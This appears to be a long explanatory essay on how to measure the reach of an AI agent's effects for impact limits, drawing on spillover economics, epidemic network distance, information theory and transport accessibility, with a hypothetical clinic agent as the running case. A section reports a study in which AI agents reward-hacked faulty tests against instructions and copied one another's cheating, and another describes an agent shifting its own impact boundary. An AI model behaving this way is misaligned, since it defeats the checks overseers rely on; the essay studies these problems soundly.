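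Park (2026), in *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers*, later used the random assignment to test the 2 km figure. If payments more than 2 km away had no effect, where they happened to go should be unrelated to how a household fared, after accounting for nearer payments. Park rejected 2 km for household spending, assets and income. The smallest radius that was not rejected was 6 km for spending and 4 km for assets and income.

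With these wider radii, the estimated gain per dollar fell from about $2.50 to $1.60, but the standard error was $1.10, so the data are consistent with either figure. For spending and assets, even the wider rings failed a further test. One explanation is that some effects reach everyone who uses the same market. Such a shared effect explains little of the difference between neighbours, so the criterion Egger and colleagues used would tend to miss it, and no set of rings would capture it.

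Faridani and Niehaus (2022), in *Linear estimation of global average treatment effects*, assume that spillovers can reach anyone but fade with distance at some minimum rate, and use that rate to choose the radius within which to measure them. Their wider radius gives a 22% larger estimate of how much consumption would rise if everyone were treated rather than no one.

The right radius also depends on the effect being measured. For a public-works programme in India, Park estimated a radius of 14.1 km for earnings from the programme and 25.8 km for wages from other work. A designer who wants a single radius for an AI would have to choose one for all its effects, probably without an experiment to go by.

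Where the circle is centred also matters. The Kenyan money came from donors outside the study area and arrived by mobile phone. The effects looked local because Egger and colleagues measured distance from the villages where people spent the money. A 2 km circle around a donor's office abroad would have contained none of these effects.

### A ten-kilometre limit for the clinic

Suppose the clinic's owner forbids the agent to change anything more than 10 km from the building. The bakery and the clinic's patients are within that distance, but the hospital's patients and most users of the code library are not.

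The zone should clearly include the clinic's patients, since the agent works for them. Including the bakery serves no purpose, because the agent's job never requires it to affect the bakery. Yet the limit would not restrict the agent's effects on the bakery, even if it found a way to block the bakery's card payments.

Placing the library's users outside the boundary protects nearly five million people from a bad edit, which the owner would surely want. It also forbids a good edit that fixes a fault for all of them, although the owner might accept that loss. The few users who live on the clinic's street would be inside the boundary and have no protection.

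To enforce the limit, the owner must also decide where a change takes place. If the library's files sit on a server 3 km from the clinic, an edit to them is inside the circle, but most of the programs it could break are far outside. A check on the file's location would approve the edit. To stop it, a check would have to trace which programs use the file and where people run them.

The hospital is the hardest case because some effects there are part of the agent's job. When the agent repairs a fault in how the booking software sends referrals, appointments change 40 km away. Under the 10 km limit, the agent would have to leave the fault unrepaired, and patients might miss treatment.

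The owner could widen the circle to just over 40 km, but that would cover more than 16 times the area and let the agent affect everyone in it. The wider circle would still include the bakery, as would any circle that is centered on the clinic and reaches the hospital.

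## Network distance as the boundary

The hospital lies outside the clinic's ten-kilometre circle, but a referral reaches it over a single link between two computer systems. A boundary based on *network distance* depends on links like this one and ignores physical distance. A network consists of points, called nodes, and the links along which effects can pass from one node to another. The network distance from one node to another is the length of the shortest path between them.

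### Steps, time and cost

Designers can measure a path in steps, time or cost. The length of each link is then 1, the time an effect takes to cross it, or the cost of crossing it. The choice can change which path is shortest. For example, a letter from the clinic to the hospital takes one step and two days, while an email that a colleague forwards to the hospital takes two steps and a few minutes.

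The distance may also depend on direction. A fault in the code library can break the booking software, which depends on it, but a fault in the booking software doesn't harm the library. The booking software is therefore one step from the library, but there may be no path back. To limit an AI's impact, designers need the distance from the AI to the things it might change.

### Effective distance

Counting steps treats a heavily used link and a rarely used one as equally short. The difference matters to epidemiologists because a disease is more likely to travel on a busy flight route than on a quiet one. *Global disease spread* (2008) says the number of steps is "not completely irrelevant" to when an epidemic reaches a city, but that distances that account for traffic should predict arrival times better.

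Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, proposed an *effective distance* of this kind. The length of a link is

d = 1 − log P

where P is the share of a node's outgoing traffic that uses the link, and log is the natural logarithm. If half the passengers leaving an airport fly to one destination, P is 0.5, log P is about −0.69 and the link has a length of 1.69. If 1% fly to another destination, log P is about −4.61 and the length is 5.61. A link that carries all the traffic has a length of 1, and a link that carries none is infinitely long.

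*Analysis and Applications of Population Flows in a Networked SEIRS Epidemic Process* (Butler, Stern and Paré, 2023) derives the logarithm by following a traveller who picks each link at random, with a probability equal to its share of the traffic. The probability of a route is the product of its links' probabilities, so a 50% link followed by a 1% link has a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Lengths have to add up along a route, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so log 0.005 (−5.30) is log 0.5 (−0.69) plus log 0.01 (−4.61). The minus sign in the formula makes a less probable route longer.

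The added 1 favours routes with fewer links. Klamser, Zachariae and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inferring country-specific import risk of diseases from the world air transportation network* that without it, two routes would be equally long whenever their link probabilities had the same product. A single 25% link and a chain of two 50% links both have a probability of 0.25, so both would have a length of 1.39. With 1 added for each link, the single link has a length of 2.39 and the chain 3.39.

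*Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (Iannelli, Koher and colleagues, 2017) shows that the right constant depends on the disease, and is larger when infections multiply quickly compared with how often people travel. A value of 1 fits a disease whose daily growth rate is nearly five times the daily rate of travel. Anyone applying the formula to an AI's effects would have to find or guess a corresponding value.

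The effective distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest route between them, which may have more steps than other routes. Suppose airport A sends 1% of its passengers straight to C and 50% to B, and B sends 50% of its passengers to C. The direct route has a length of 5.61 and the route through B has a length of 3.39, so the effective distance from A to C is 3.39.

Effective distance usually differs by direction. If a small island airport sends all its passengers to a large hub, the distance from the island to the hub is 1. If the hub sends one passenger in a thousand to the island, the distance back is 7.91. Kuo and Chiu (2021), in *Airline transportation and arrival time of international disease spread*, calculated these distances from 2017 flight schedules. The distance from Wuhan to Bangkok was 3.21, which corresponds to about 11% of the flights leaving Wuhan. The distance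 back was 6.30, which corresponds to about 0.5% of the flights leaving Bangkok.

This asymmetry causes problems for an AI at a hub. Its outgoing traffic is split among so many links that every neighbour seems far away, even though the AI can affect all of them. A zone would let it change very little, while a budget that discounts distant effects would understate its impact.

### How well effective distance predicts epidemics

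Brockmann and Helbing built a network of 4,069 airports and 25,453 direct connections, and simulated a pandemic that began in Hong Kong. In each place, people caught the disease and recovered, and some flew elsewhere in proportion to real passenger traffic. The researchers then measured how well distance from Hong Kong predicted when the disease arrived, using R², the share of the variation in arrival times that a linear relationship with distance accounts for.

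In the simulation, geographic distance had an R² of 0.34 and effective distance had an R² of 0.973. For the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, which spread from Mexico to the 140 countries in the data, geographic distance had an R² of 0.04. Because the simulated travellers moved according to the same traffic shares that define effective distance, the simulation result confirms that the most probable routes dominate in such a model, but doesn't show whether they do in real epidemics.

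Brockmann and Helbing describe the relationship between effective distance and real arrival dates as clear and linear for H1N1 and the 2003 SARS epidemic, but their main text gives no R² values. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius (2020), in *Calculation of Epidemic Arrival Time Distributions using Branching processes*, repeated the comparison using flight data that Brockmann supplied. They found an R² of about 0.55 for H1N1 and less than 0.3 for SARS, and could not reproduce the much tighter fit in the original graphs.

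South Korea was one of the clearest wrong predictions. Its air traffic with China put it close to the outbreak, but SARS arrived there 160 days after the first reports in China, more than three months later than in the United States. The traffic share would have to be about a hundredth of the recorded one to predict such a late arrival, so Jamieson-Lane and Blasius doubt that errors in the flight data explain the error.

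Effective distance did better than geographic distance in other tests, by varying margins. Klamser and colleagues compared the two for H1N1, COVID-19 and 18 variants of the COVID-19 virus, and found that effective distance predicted arrival times better, though with considerable noise. They suspect that a slowly spreading disease gains new sources along the way, so distance from the first outbreak matters less.

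Kuo and Chiu found an R² of about 0.39 between effective distance and the arrival of COVID-19 in different countries, and a lower R² for geographic distance. Among counties in Minnesota, Butler and colleagues found that the correlation with arrival time was 0.53 for effective distance and 0.48 for geographic distance. The gap may be small because most trips within one state are short drives, so the busiest links mostly join neighbouring counties.

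The method can also work on networks other than flights. In 2011, contaminated sprouts from a farm in the Uelzen district of northern Germany caused an outbreak of *E. coli* infections. Brockmann and Helbing used estimated food shipments between 412 German districts to trace the pattern of cases back to a source. They identified Uelzen as the most likely source in the first three of the four weeks they examined, although some other districts came close.

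In Brockmann and Helbing's model, arrival time is effective distance divided by a speed, and only the speed depends on the disease. Any disease should therefore take twice as long to reach a place at distance 10 as a place at distance 5. If an AI's effects behaved this way, designers could decide what counts as near without knowing in advance what kind of effect to expect. The results for SARS suggest that ranking places by effective distance would produce serious errors even with a good map of the network.

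### Counting every route

Effective distance uses only the best route, which is misleading when many weaker routes lead to the same place. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius illustrate this with a network shaped like a spinning top. Half the travellers leaving the centre go up, through a single stop, to the top node. The other half go down, through one of 80 stops, to the bottom node. In simulations, an epidemic reaches the top and the bottom at the same time on average. But each route to the bottom begins with a link that carries 1/160 of the traffic leaving the centre, so the effective distance is 7.08 to the bottom and 2.69 to the top.

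Iannelli and colleagues correct this with a *random-walk effective distance*, which adds up all the routes. With the constant set to 1, it is

D = −log Σ p·e⁻ⁿ

Here p is the probability of a route and n is its number of steps. The sum runs over every route, including those that visit a node more than once. On the spinning top, the 80 routes to the bottom have a combined probability of 1/2, the same as the single route to the top, so both distances are 2.69.

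Counting every route raised R² from 0.96 to 0.99 in a simulated epidemic that began in São Paulo, and from 0.99 to 1.00 on a network of 500 US airports. When Iannelli and colleagues shuffled the links of the US network at random, R² fell to 0.94 for the older measure and stayed at 1.00 for the new one. The improvement is largest where many parallel routes matter. In a network that branches like a tree, one route dominates, so the two measures do equally well.

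These were all simulations. For the real spread of COVID-19, Kuo and Chiu found that the random-walk version did worse than the shortest-path version. They suggest this was because airlines had cancelled many of the flights in their 2017 schedules.

Adding routes to a network can only shorten distances, so more of an AI's effects would be near. A budget with a decay function would then count more of its effects, making the limit stricter, while a zone with a fixed radius would let the AI change more things, making the limit looser.

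### Small worlds

In many large networks, a few steps are enough to reach almost everyone. The usual measure is the *average path length*, which the textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) defines as the expected length of the shortest path between two nodes picked at random.

Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed in 1998 how a network that looks local can have very short paths. In a ring of 1,000 people who each know the five nearest people on either side, news moves at most five places per step, so it needs 100 steps to reach the person opposite, and about 50 on average. Moving one end of a randomly chosen link to someone elsewhere in the ring creates a shortcut, which shortens paths for everyone near either end as well as the two people it joins. Moving one link in a hundred this way cuts the average path length by well over half, yet most people's acquaintances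 still know one another. Watts and Strogatz called such networks *small worlds*.

Shortcuts also change where an outbreak spreads. Many historical epidemics crossed the land as a wave, whereas air travel and communication media let clusters appear in distant places, as Taylor, Klimm and colleagues note in *Topological data analysis of contagion maps for examining spreading processes on networks*.

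*Four Degrees of Separation* (2011) measured all of Facebook, which then had about 721 million active users and 69 billion friendships. The average distance between two users was 4.74 steps. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011) reports that 92% of pairs were within five steps of each other and 99.6% within six.

Multiplication explains most of this. The totals imply about 190 friends per user. If no two people had friends in common, each user would have about 36,000 people two steps away, 7 million three steps away and over a billion four steps away, which is more than the entire network. Real friendships overlap, so the numbers grow slightly more slowly.

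A limit counted in steps therefore has few useful settings. On Facebook, a radius of three steps covers a small minority of users and five covers almost all. Effective distance allows a finer choice of limit. In Kuo and Chiu's data, airports were at effective distances of 3.2 to 18.9 from Wuhan, with a median of 12.8.

An effect may weaken as it spreads, so reaching everyone doesn't necessarily mean affecting everyone much. A boundary set at a fixed number of steps can't account for this, because it depends only on whether a path that short exists.

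### The network around an AI agent

For an AI agent, the nodes would be the accounts, files, programs, people and other agents that it might affect. Permissions are the easiest links to map. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) draws a directed link wherever one party has permission to access or influence another. For example, a user has a link to their own calendar but not to another user's, and the agent has its own links. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents' interactions, describes research that defines an action's scope as every resource reachable in such a graph. That definition sets no distance limit, so a resource ten steps away counts as much as an adjacent one.

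*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's *blast radius* as everything that one mistake can reach before the agent needs a new authorisation. In one incident it describes, an agent could reach both a database and the data needed to restore it. Storing the backup on another continent would not have helped, because the agent's permissions would still have given it access. A warning in the agent's instructions does not remove such access either.

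*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) measures distance on a company's hierarchy. The distance between two things depends on how far up the hierarchy the first unit containing both is, so two files in one team's folder are closer than two files in separate divisions. A shortcut between divisions does not change this distance. This avoids the small-world problem, but it means the measure could miss a real route of influence. The theory therefore needs its second component, a directed graph of which agents could influence which others through shared resources or messages.

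Messages between agents can extend a network beyond what its owner knows about. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners worry that a company's agent will contact another firm's agent, which may have unauthorised access to a fourth or fifth party. One healthcare professional said that if someone with access to patient records creates an agent and lets a colleague use it, the colleague can access the records through the agent.

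Some agent networks are already small worlds. Moltbook, a forum designed mainly for AI agents, reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026 (*Let There Be Claws*, 2026). Three studies of its interactions found average path lengths of 2.39 (*The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 2026), 2.91 (*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, 2026) and 3.44 (*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, 2026). In the network with the longest paths, agents had about four connections on average. These figures may partly reflect human behaviour, since the study that found 2.91 could not confirm that agents wrote all the posts. A reply also doesn't prove that one agent changed what another did.

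Tools and software dependencies add more links. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024, by connecting to programs called servers that offer the tools. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, mapped 124,267 servers and 1.3 million tool specifications. *MCP-Eco* (2026) links servers to the software projects that use them, relying partly on configuration files that record which servers developers chose.

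Agents with no tools in common may still depend on the same company. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) measured how concentrated the hosting of remote servers is among network providers by summing the squares of the providers' shares. The result was 0.736, where 1 means a single provider. One provider with about 86% of the servers and many tiny rivals would give that figure. If a shared provider counts as a link, most of these servers are two steps from one another.

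Traffic shares are harder to obtain than links. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked 177,000 MCP tools and used monthly downloads as a stand-in for use. According to the summary of its results in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), software development made up 90% of server downloads, and the proportion of tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% in about 15 months. But downloads measure a tool's overall popularity, so they don't give P, which is a share of one node's outgoing traffic.

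An agent's own activity log would be a better source. The 2025 survey *Graphs Meet AI Agents* describes systems that arrange tools in a directed graph, because only a few tools are likely to follow any given one. The share of times each tool follows another in the log could serve as P.

### A two-step limit for the clinic

Suppose the clinic's owner lets the agent change anything within two steps of the booking software. The agent can now repair the referrals, because the hospital's patients are two steps away. The bakery, at six steps, is outside the boundary. Both results are better than those the ten-kilometre circle gave.

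But the code library's five million users are also two steps away, so no radius in steps separates them from the hospital's patients.

Counting steps outward from the agent, in the direction effects travel, makes the problem worse. The agent can edit the library directly, so the library's users are two steps from the agent. The hospital's patients are three steps away, because a change has to pass through the booking software and the hospital's appointment system to reach them. A two-step limit would therefore permit the library edit and forbid the referral repair.

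A one-day time limit would separate the groups, counting the hospital as nearby but excluding most of the library's users. A referral might reach the hospital within seconds, while most programmers might install a new version of the library days or weeks after its release. If the agent made a bad edit to the library anyway, the delay would give someone a chance to withdraw it.

Effective distance could also separate them. In another invented example, 2% of the booking software's outgoing traffic, including what the agent sends, goes to the hospital and 0.1% goes to the library, which gives links of length 4.91 and 7.91. If the hospital's system sends everything on to its patients and the library sends everything on to its users, each second link adds 1, for totals of 5.91 and 8.91. A radius of 7 then includes the hospital's patients and excludes the library's users.

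This works only because the agent rarely edits the library, and how often it makes edits has little to do with how much damage one could cause. Effective distance assumes that effects spread roughly as passengers do, in proportion to traffic. But an AI chooses where to act, and can use a link that carries 0.1% of the traffic whenever that link serves its goal.

The agent could also move the boundary. If it edited the library often enough that those edits made up 5% of the traffic, the users' distance would fall to about 5 and they would be inside the zone. The owner could prevent this by fixing the shares in advance, for example from records of the staff who maintained the software before the agent did.

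Even with fixed shares, a link's length would depend on the proportion of messages it carries rather than the number. A 1% link from a large system that sends ten million messages a day carries 100,000 of them and has a length of 5.61, while a 50% link from a small office that sends twenty a day carries ten and has a length of 1.69.

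## Whether influence fades along a network

Limits based on network distance rely on effects weakening as they pass from node to node. If they don't, a change made inside a zone can spread far beyond it at full strength, and a budget that discounts distant effects will undercount them.

### What a chain of causes can carry

Information theory gives one reason to expect fading. Suppose an action A affects a first layer of things, M₁, which affects a second layer, M₂, and so on. Each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. Then

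I(A; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(A; Mₙ)

Here I(A; Mₙ) is the *mutual information* between the action and layer n, which is how many bits someone could learn about the action by examining that layer. A later layer can carry no more information about the action than an earlier one. This rule is called the *data-processing inequality*.

For example, suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each person reverses it one time in ten. After one step, the message is right 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits about the original. After five steps, it is right 66% of the time and carries 0.08 bits, and after ten, it is barely better than a coin toss. *The Telephone Theorem*, a post on such chains, argues that only information that every link preserves perfectly can survive over a long enough distance.

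*Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, uses this idea to define "far away". Two parts of a causal diagram are far apart if many layers lie between them. A person's hair bumps into air molecules, for example, but at a distance those collisions affect almost nothing except a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure. This helps with the light-cone objection, because most of the physical traces of saving a file would also affect only such quantities at a distance.

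Wentworth also proved a related result about control. It compares the probabilities of events when an agent is choosing its outputs with their probabilities in a reference case, such as random outputs. The *bits of optimization* at a layer measure how far the agent has shifted the probabilities there:

D(Mₙ) = Σ P(m) log₂ [P(m) / Q(m)]

P(m) is the probability that layer n ends up in state m when the agent chooses, Q(m) is the same probability in the reference case, and the sum runs over every possible state. If the agent makes certain a state that had a 1 in 8 chance in the reference case, the sum is 3 bits.

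The theorem is that D(Mₙ₊₁) ≤ D(Mₙ), so bits of optimization can be lost over a distance but not gained. The proof calculates the joint shift of two neighbouring layers in two ways. Starting from layer n, the joint shift is exactly D(Mₙ), because the step from n to n+1 works the same way with or without the optimization. Starting from layer n+1, it is D(Mₙ₊₁) plus a remainder that cannot be negative, so D(Mₙ₊₁) is no larger than D(Mₙ).

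So an agent whose outputs contain 10 bits of optimization cannot guarantee any distant event that had less than a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening anyway.

Armstrong and Levinstein's reference case is a switched-off AI, which sends no messages. Any message the AI sends when switched on therefore has a reference probability of zero. This makes D infinite at the first layer, so the theorem no longer limits anything further away. Designers could use random outputs as the reference instead, but they would no longer be measuring the difference the AI makes.

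### A small signal with a large effect

Even with a suitable reference case, these results don't limit harm. Suppose the only thing that matters about the clinic agent's edit to the code library is whether it contains a fault, which is one bit of information. Computers copy files exactly, so that bit reaches every user's machine intact. No layer carries more than one bit about the edit, yet that bit determines whether five million people have a working program.

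A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar point about viruses, which are tiny but can have large effects. Wentworth agreed that an interaction's physical size is an imperfect guide to its importance.

The theorem does limit precision. Someone could start a very powerful program with a short command, but the command alone would not contain enough information to specify in detail what the program did to the world. An AI with only a few bits of influence can't steer distant events towards an unlikely target of its choice, but it can still cause a disaster if a single bit is enough to set off a mechanism that already exists.

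### Decay in networked decision problems

A second group of results gives upper bounds on the size of effects. They come from research on systems such as traffic lights and wireless networks, where engineers want each controller to plan using only information from nearby.

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study a network of agents that each have a state, such as the number of cars waiting at a junction. An agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent also receives its own rewards. Let Qᵢ be the total reward that agent i can expect, given the current states and actions of every agent in the network. Now change the states and actions of all the agents more than κ (kappa) steps from i, and call the new total Qᵢ′. The *exponential decay property* is

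|Qᵢ − Qᵢ′| ≤ cρ^(κ+1)

where c is a constant and ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1. Each extra step multiplies the largest possible change by ρ.

In this model the property always holds, because the agents discount the future. A reward t time steps away counts for γ^t of its value, where γ (gamma) is below 1. The proof sets ρ equal to γ. If γ is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 1, everything more than 50 steps away can change Qᵢ by at most about 0.05.

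This is little help for limiting impact. A change that starts 51 steps away takes 51 time steps to arrive, and the formula gives it a low weight because it is late, even though the change itself may not have weakened at all. For example, patients who lose their appointments next month are harmed just as much if the agent's designers discounted that month.

Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, removed the discount, so that decay had to come from the network itself. Without a discount, the property can fail. They proved that it holds if the agents interact weakly enough. Let Cᵢⱼ be the most that a change in agent j's current state can alter the probabilities of agent i's next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. For j = i, it also covers changes in the agent's own action. The condition is that, for every agent i,

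Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ρ < 1

If an agent has a self-influence of 0.1 and four neighbours with an influence of 0.2 each, the sum is 0.9, which meets the condition. With ten such neighbours, the sum is 2.1, so the theorem does not apply.

*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) gives a less demanding condition for influence to fade, which also takes the agents' behaviour into account. In its simplest example, agent 2 copies agent 1's last action, so the link between them is as strong as possible. But if agent 1 acts almost the same way in every state, a disturbance to its state hardly affects agent 2. Designers can therefore make effects fade faster by having agents react less sharply to their states, though the agents may then perform worse.

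*On the unimportance of distant players in sparse stochastic differential network games* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about games on large networks with few links per player. A player loses little by ignoring distant players, unless interactions are too strong or spread too fast.

### Fading for each person, growing in total

All these results concern the effect on one agent. An impact penalty has to add up the effects on everyone, and the number of people within reach usually grows with distance.

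Suppose an action has an effect of size 1 on its target, and each node passes a fraction a of the effect it receives to each of k new neighbours. The effect on each node n steps away is aⁿ. There are kⁿ such nodes, so the total effect at that distance is (ka)ⁿ. The table uses a = 0.2.

| Steps away | Effect on each node | Total with 4 new neighbours each | Total with 10 new neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|
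| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.51 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.41 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.33 | 32 |

The effect on each node is the same in both networks and fades quickly. With four new neighbours, the total effect at each distance fades too, and the totals at all distances beyond the target add up to no more than 4. With ten, the total doubles at every step. The dividing line is ka = 1, which here means five new neighbours.

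Both networks satisfy the weak-interaction condition that Qu, Lin and colleagues use, because effects travel only outwards and each node receives influence from just one other node, at a strength of 0.2. The condition limits how much influence a node receives, but not how many others it influences. It therefore implies that distant events will hardly affect any one hospital, but it doesn't limit an AI's total effect on all hospitals.

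Whether the total matters depends on what the numbers measure. If an effect of 1 is an hour's delay, each of the 100,000 people five steps away in the larger network loses about one second, which designers might reasonably ignore. If an effect of 1 is the certain loss of someone's medical records, each of those people has a 0.00032 chance of losing theirs, and about 32 of them will.

A decay function can hide this growth. If a budget halves the weight of an effect with each step, the weighted total in the larger network is 1 at every distance, including the fifth step, where the true total is 32. The budget further reduces effects that have already weakened along the way.

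Real networks eventually run out of new neighbours, so the total cannot keep doubling. In a small-world network, though, this may happen only after the effect has reached nearly everyone.

In *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) looked for the same kind of dividing line in simulated epidemics. At each time step, an infected node had a 10% chance of infecting each healthy neighbour and a 50% chance of recovering. An infection lasted two steps on average, so a node with five healthy neighbours would infect about one of them. They calculated a growth factor for each of 500 random networks of 500 nodes. In a network where every node has the same number of neighbours, this factor passes 1 at five neighbours.

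The factor strongly predicted both how many nodes became infected and how far the infection travelled. Infections that began at poorly connected nodes mostly stayed small, while those that began at hubs and other well-connected nodes spread much further. One node stayed infected throughout each simulation, so these results describe a lasting source rather than a brief disturbance.

### Supply chains after the 2011 earthquake

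Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, measured whether the effects of the earthquake that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 faded along supply chains. They used a credit agency's records of Japanese firms' suppliers and customers to identify 20,861 firms in the disaster area and count how many supply links separated other firms from those firms. They then compared the sales growth of firms one to four links away with that of firms five or more links away.

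Firms near the disaster might have suffered for other reasons, such as damaged roads. Carvalho and colleagues therefore left out every firm based in the four worst-hit prefectures, compared firms within the same prefecture and industry, and adjusted for physical distance from the disaster area.

| Links from the disaster area | Loss of sales growth, customers | Loss of sales growth, suppliers |
|---|---|---|
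| 1 | 3.8 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The losses faded slowly with distance. Between one and four links away, they shrank by an average of about 18% per link for customers and 31% for suppliers. At the customers' rate, the total loss would grow with each link if each firm passed its losses on to more than about 1.2 new customers. Firms had 5.6 customers on average, although many firms had customers in common.

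The shock seems to have weakened very little across the first link. Growth at firms inside the disaster area was 3.3 points lower than at firms outside the four prefectures, about the same as the loss among their direct customers. The two figures are based on different comparison groups, so they are only roughly comparable.

Several checks support the supply-chain explanation. The groups had grown at similar rates before the earthquake. The pattern also appeared in western Japan, which has a largely separate electricity grid and escaped the power shortages. When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real supply links with random ones, the pattern almost disappeared. Among firms with a single site, the loss one link away was smaller, at 2.3 points for both customers and suppliers, so the main figures may include some damage to branches inside the disaster area.

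Carvalho and colleagues fitted an economic model to the data to estimate the total damage. In the model, the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points. More than half of the damage therefore depended on links to firms outside the area, even though the loss per firm shrank with each link.

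The comparison may also have understated the losses, because firms five or more links away could have lost sales too. Extending the study to a fifth link would have left very few firms to compare with, because most of the network was already within four links.

### Cheating among AI agents

A loss of sales can shrink as firms find other suppliers, but a copied behaviour can spread without weakening. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from their neighbours. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents could report the fault, submit honest code that failed, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code to produce the answer the test expected.

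The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, and left the other 191 free to choose.

Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents cheating across the networks rose from 11% in the first round in which they could see the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. If every cheater had six new neighbours and each of them followed with a probability of 0.44, cheating would multiply by 2.6 each round. It actually multiplied by about 1.4 each round, probably in part because neighbours overlap and some agents had several cheating neighbours.

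The planted cheater did not cause all of this cheating. It had only six neighbours, but 11% of 191 is 21 agents, so some must have started cheating without seeing its code. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can prompt this, since 14% of agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated, compared with none of those that saw no earlier work. Because cheating started independently in several places, the networks can't show how quickly one agent's influence fades with distance. They do show that it need not fade from one neighbour to the next, because an agent that copies a cheat cheats as fully as the first one did.

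Two things did limit the spread. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. And when the networks moved on to a second problem, nobody cheated. The model also matters. In Vaid's smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. In the earlier calculation, a was zero for that model, so the cheating would have stopped at the first link.

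### Two mistakes by the clinic's agent

The same calculation can distinguish two groups that a count of steps could not. Suppose the clinic's agent sends 100 wrong appointment times to the hospital, and the staff catch four in five. Each mistake they miss takes a slot from one other patient, whose new appointment the staff also check. With a = 0.2 and k = 1, the mistakes affect about 20 patients, then 4, then fewer than one, for a total of about 25.

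Now suppose the agent puts a fault into the code library. Every program that installs the new version gets an exact copy of the fault, so a is 1. If a tenth of the five million users install the new version before someone withdraws it, the fault reaches 500,000 people at full strength. Both groups are two steps from the booking software, but the second mistake affects 20,000 times as many people.

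## Reach weighted by what can be reached

A count of steps treats the hospital's patients and the library's users alike because it leaves out what lies at the end of a path. Transport planning had a similar gap. According to the textbook chapter *Transportation, Accessibility, and the Built Environment*, road planners put fast driving ahead of access for more than 50 years. A fast road does little for the people beside it if it leads to few jobs or shops.

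### From "how far" to "how much"

The standard measure of access goes back to a master's thesis in city planning. Hansen (1959), in *Accessibility and Residential Growth*, rejected distance from the city centre as a measure of access. Another index added up how far everyone in the city would have to travel to gather in one place, but Hansen regarded this as a measure of how easy contact was, and wanted to know how much contact was possible. The thesis therefore defines accessibility as "the potential of opportunities for interaction". An *opportunity* is anything worth reaching, such as a job, a shop or another person. The accessibility of zone 1 is

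A₁ = S₂/T₁₂ˣ + S₃/T₁₃ˣ + …

where S₂ is the number of opportunities in zone 2, T₁₂ is the travel time from zone 1 to zone 2, and x sets how quickly distance reduces their value. For jobs, Hansen used an x of 2.2. In a worked example, 6,000 jobs that are 26 minutes away contribute 4.6 to a zone's accessibility, and 6,000 jobs that are 16 minutes away contribute 13.3. A large city some distance away can therefore count for more than a village next door.

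The exponent was 2.35 for social visits and 3.00 for shopping. Doubling the travel time cuts a shop's contribution to an eighth, but a job's only to about a fifth. Hansen attributes the difference to people caring less about the length of a journey when choosing a job than when buying aspirin.

Since then, accessibility has taken on many meanings, as Geurs and van Wee (2023), in *Accessibility*, observe. Verma, Debnath and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a generalized accessibility measure for transportation equity and efficiency*, give a general formula that covers the most widely used versions:

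A = Σ O·f(c)

O is the number or weight of opportunities at a destination, c is the cost of getting there, and f is the decay function. The sum runs over all destinations.

### Cut-offs and gradual decay

The simplest decay function is 1 up to a limit and 0 beyond it. It produces a count, such as the number of jobs within 30 minutes, which planners call *cumulative opportunities*. In *The dimensions of accessibility*, Bruno, Campanelli and colleagues (2025) recount how planners and the public preferred such counts to a more elaborate index because the counts were clear.

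The count gives a job one minute away the same weight as a job 30 minutes away, and gives a job 31 minutes away no weight. If a town has 1,000 jobs within 29 minutes and a business park with 9,000 more is 31 minutes away, a 30-minute limit gives 1,000 jobs and a 32-minute limit gives 10,000. Around Chicago, Verma and colleagues found that a 60-minute driving limit overstated access by up to 800% compared with a measure with gradual decay. The error was largest in remote areas and grew as the limit rose.

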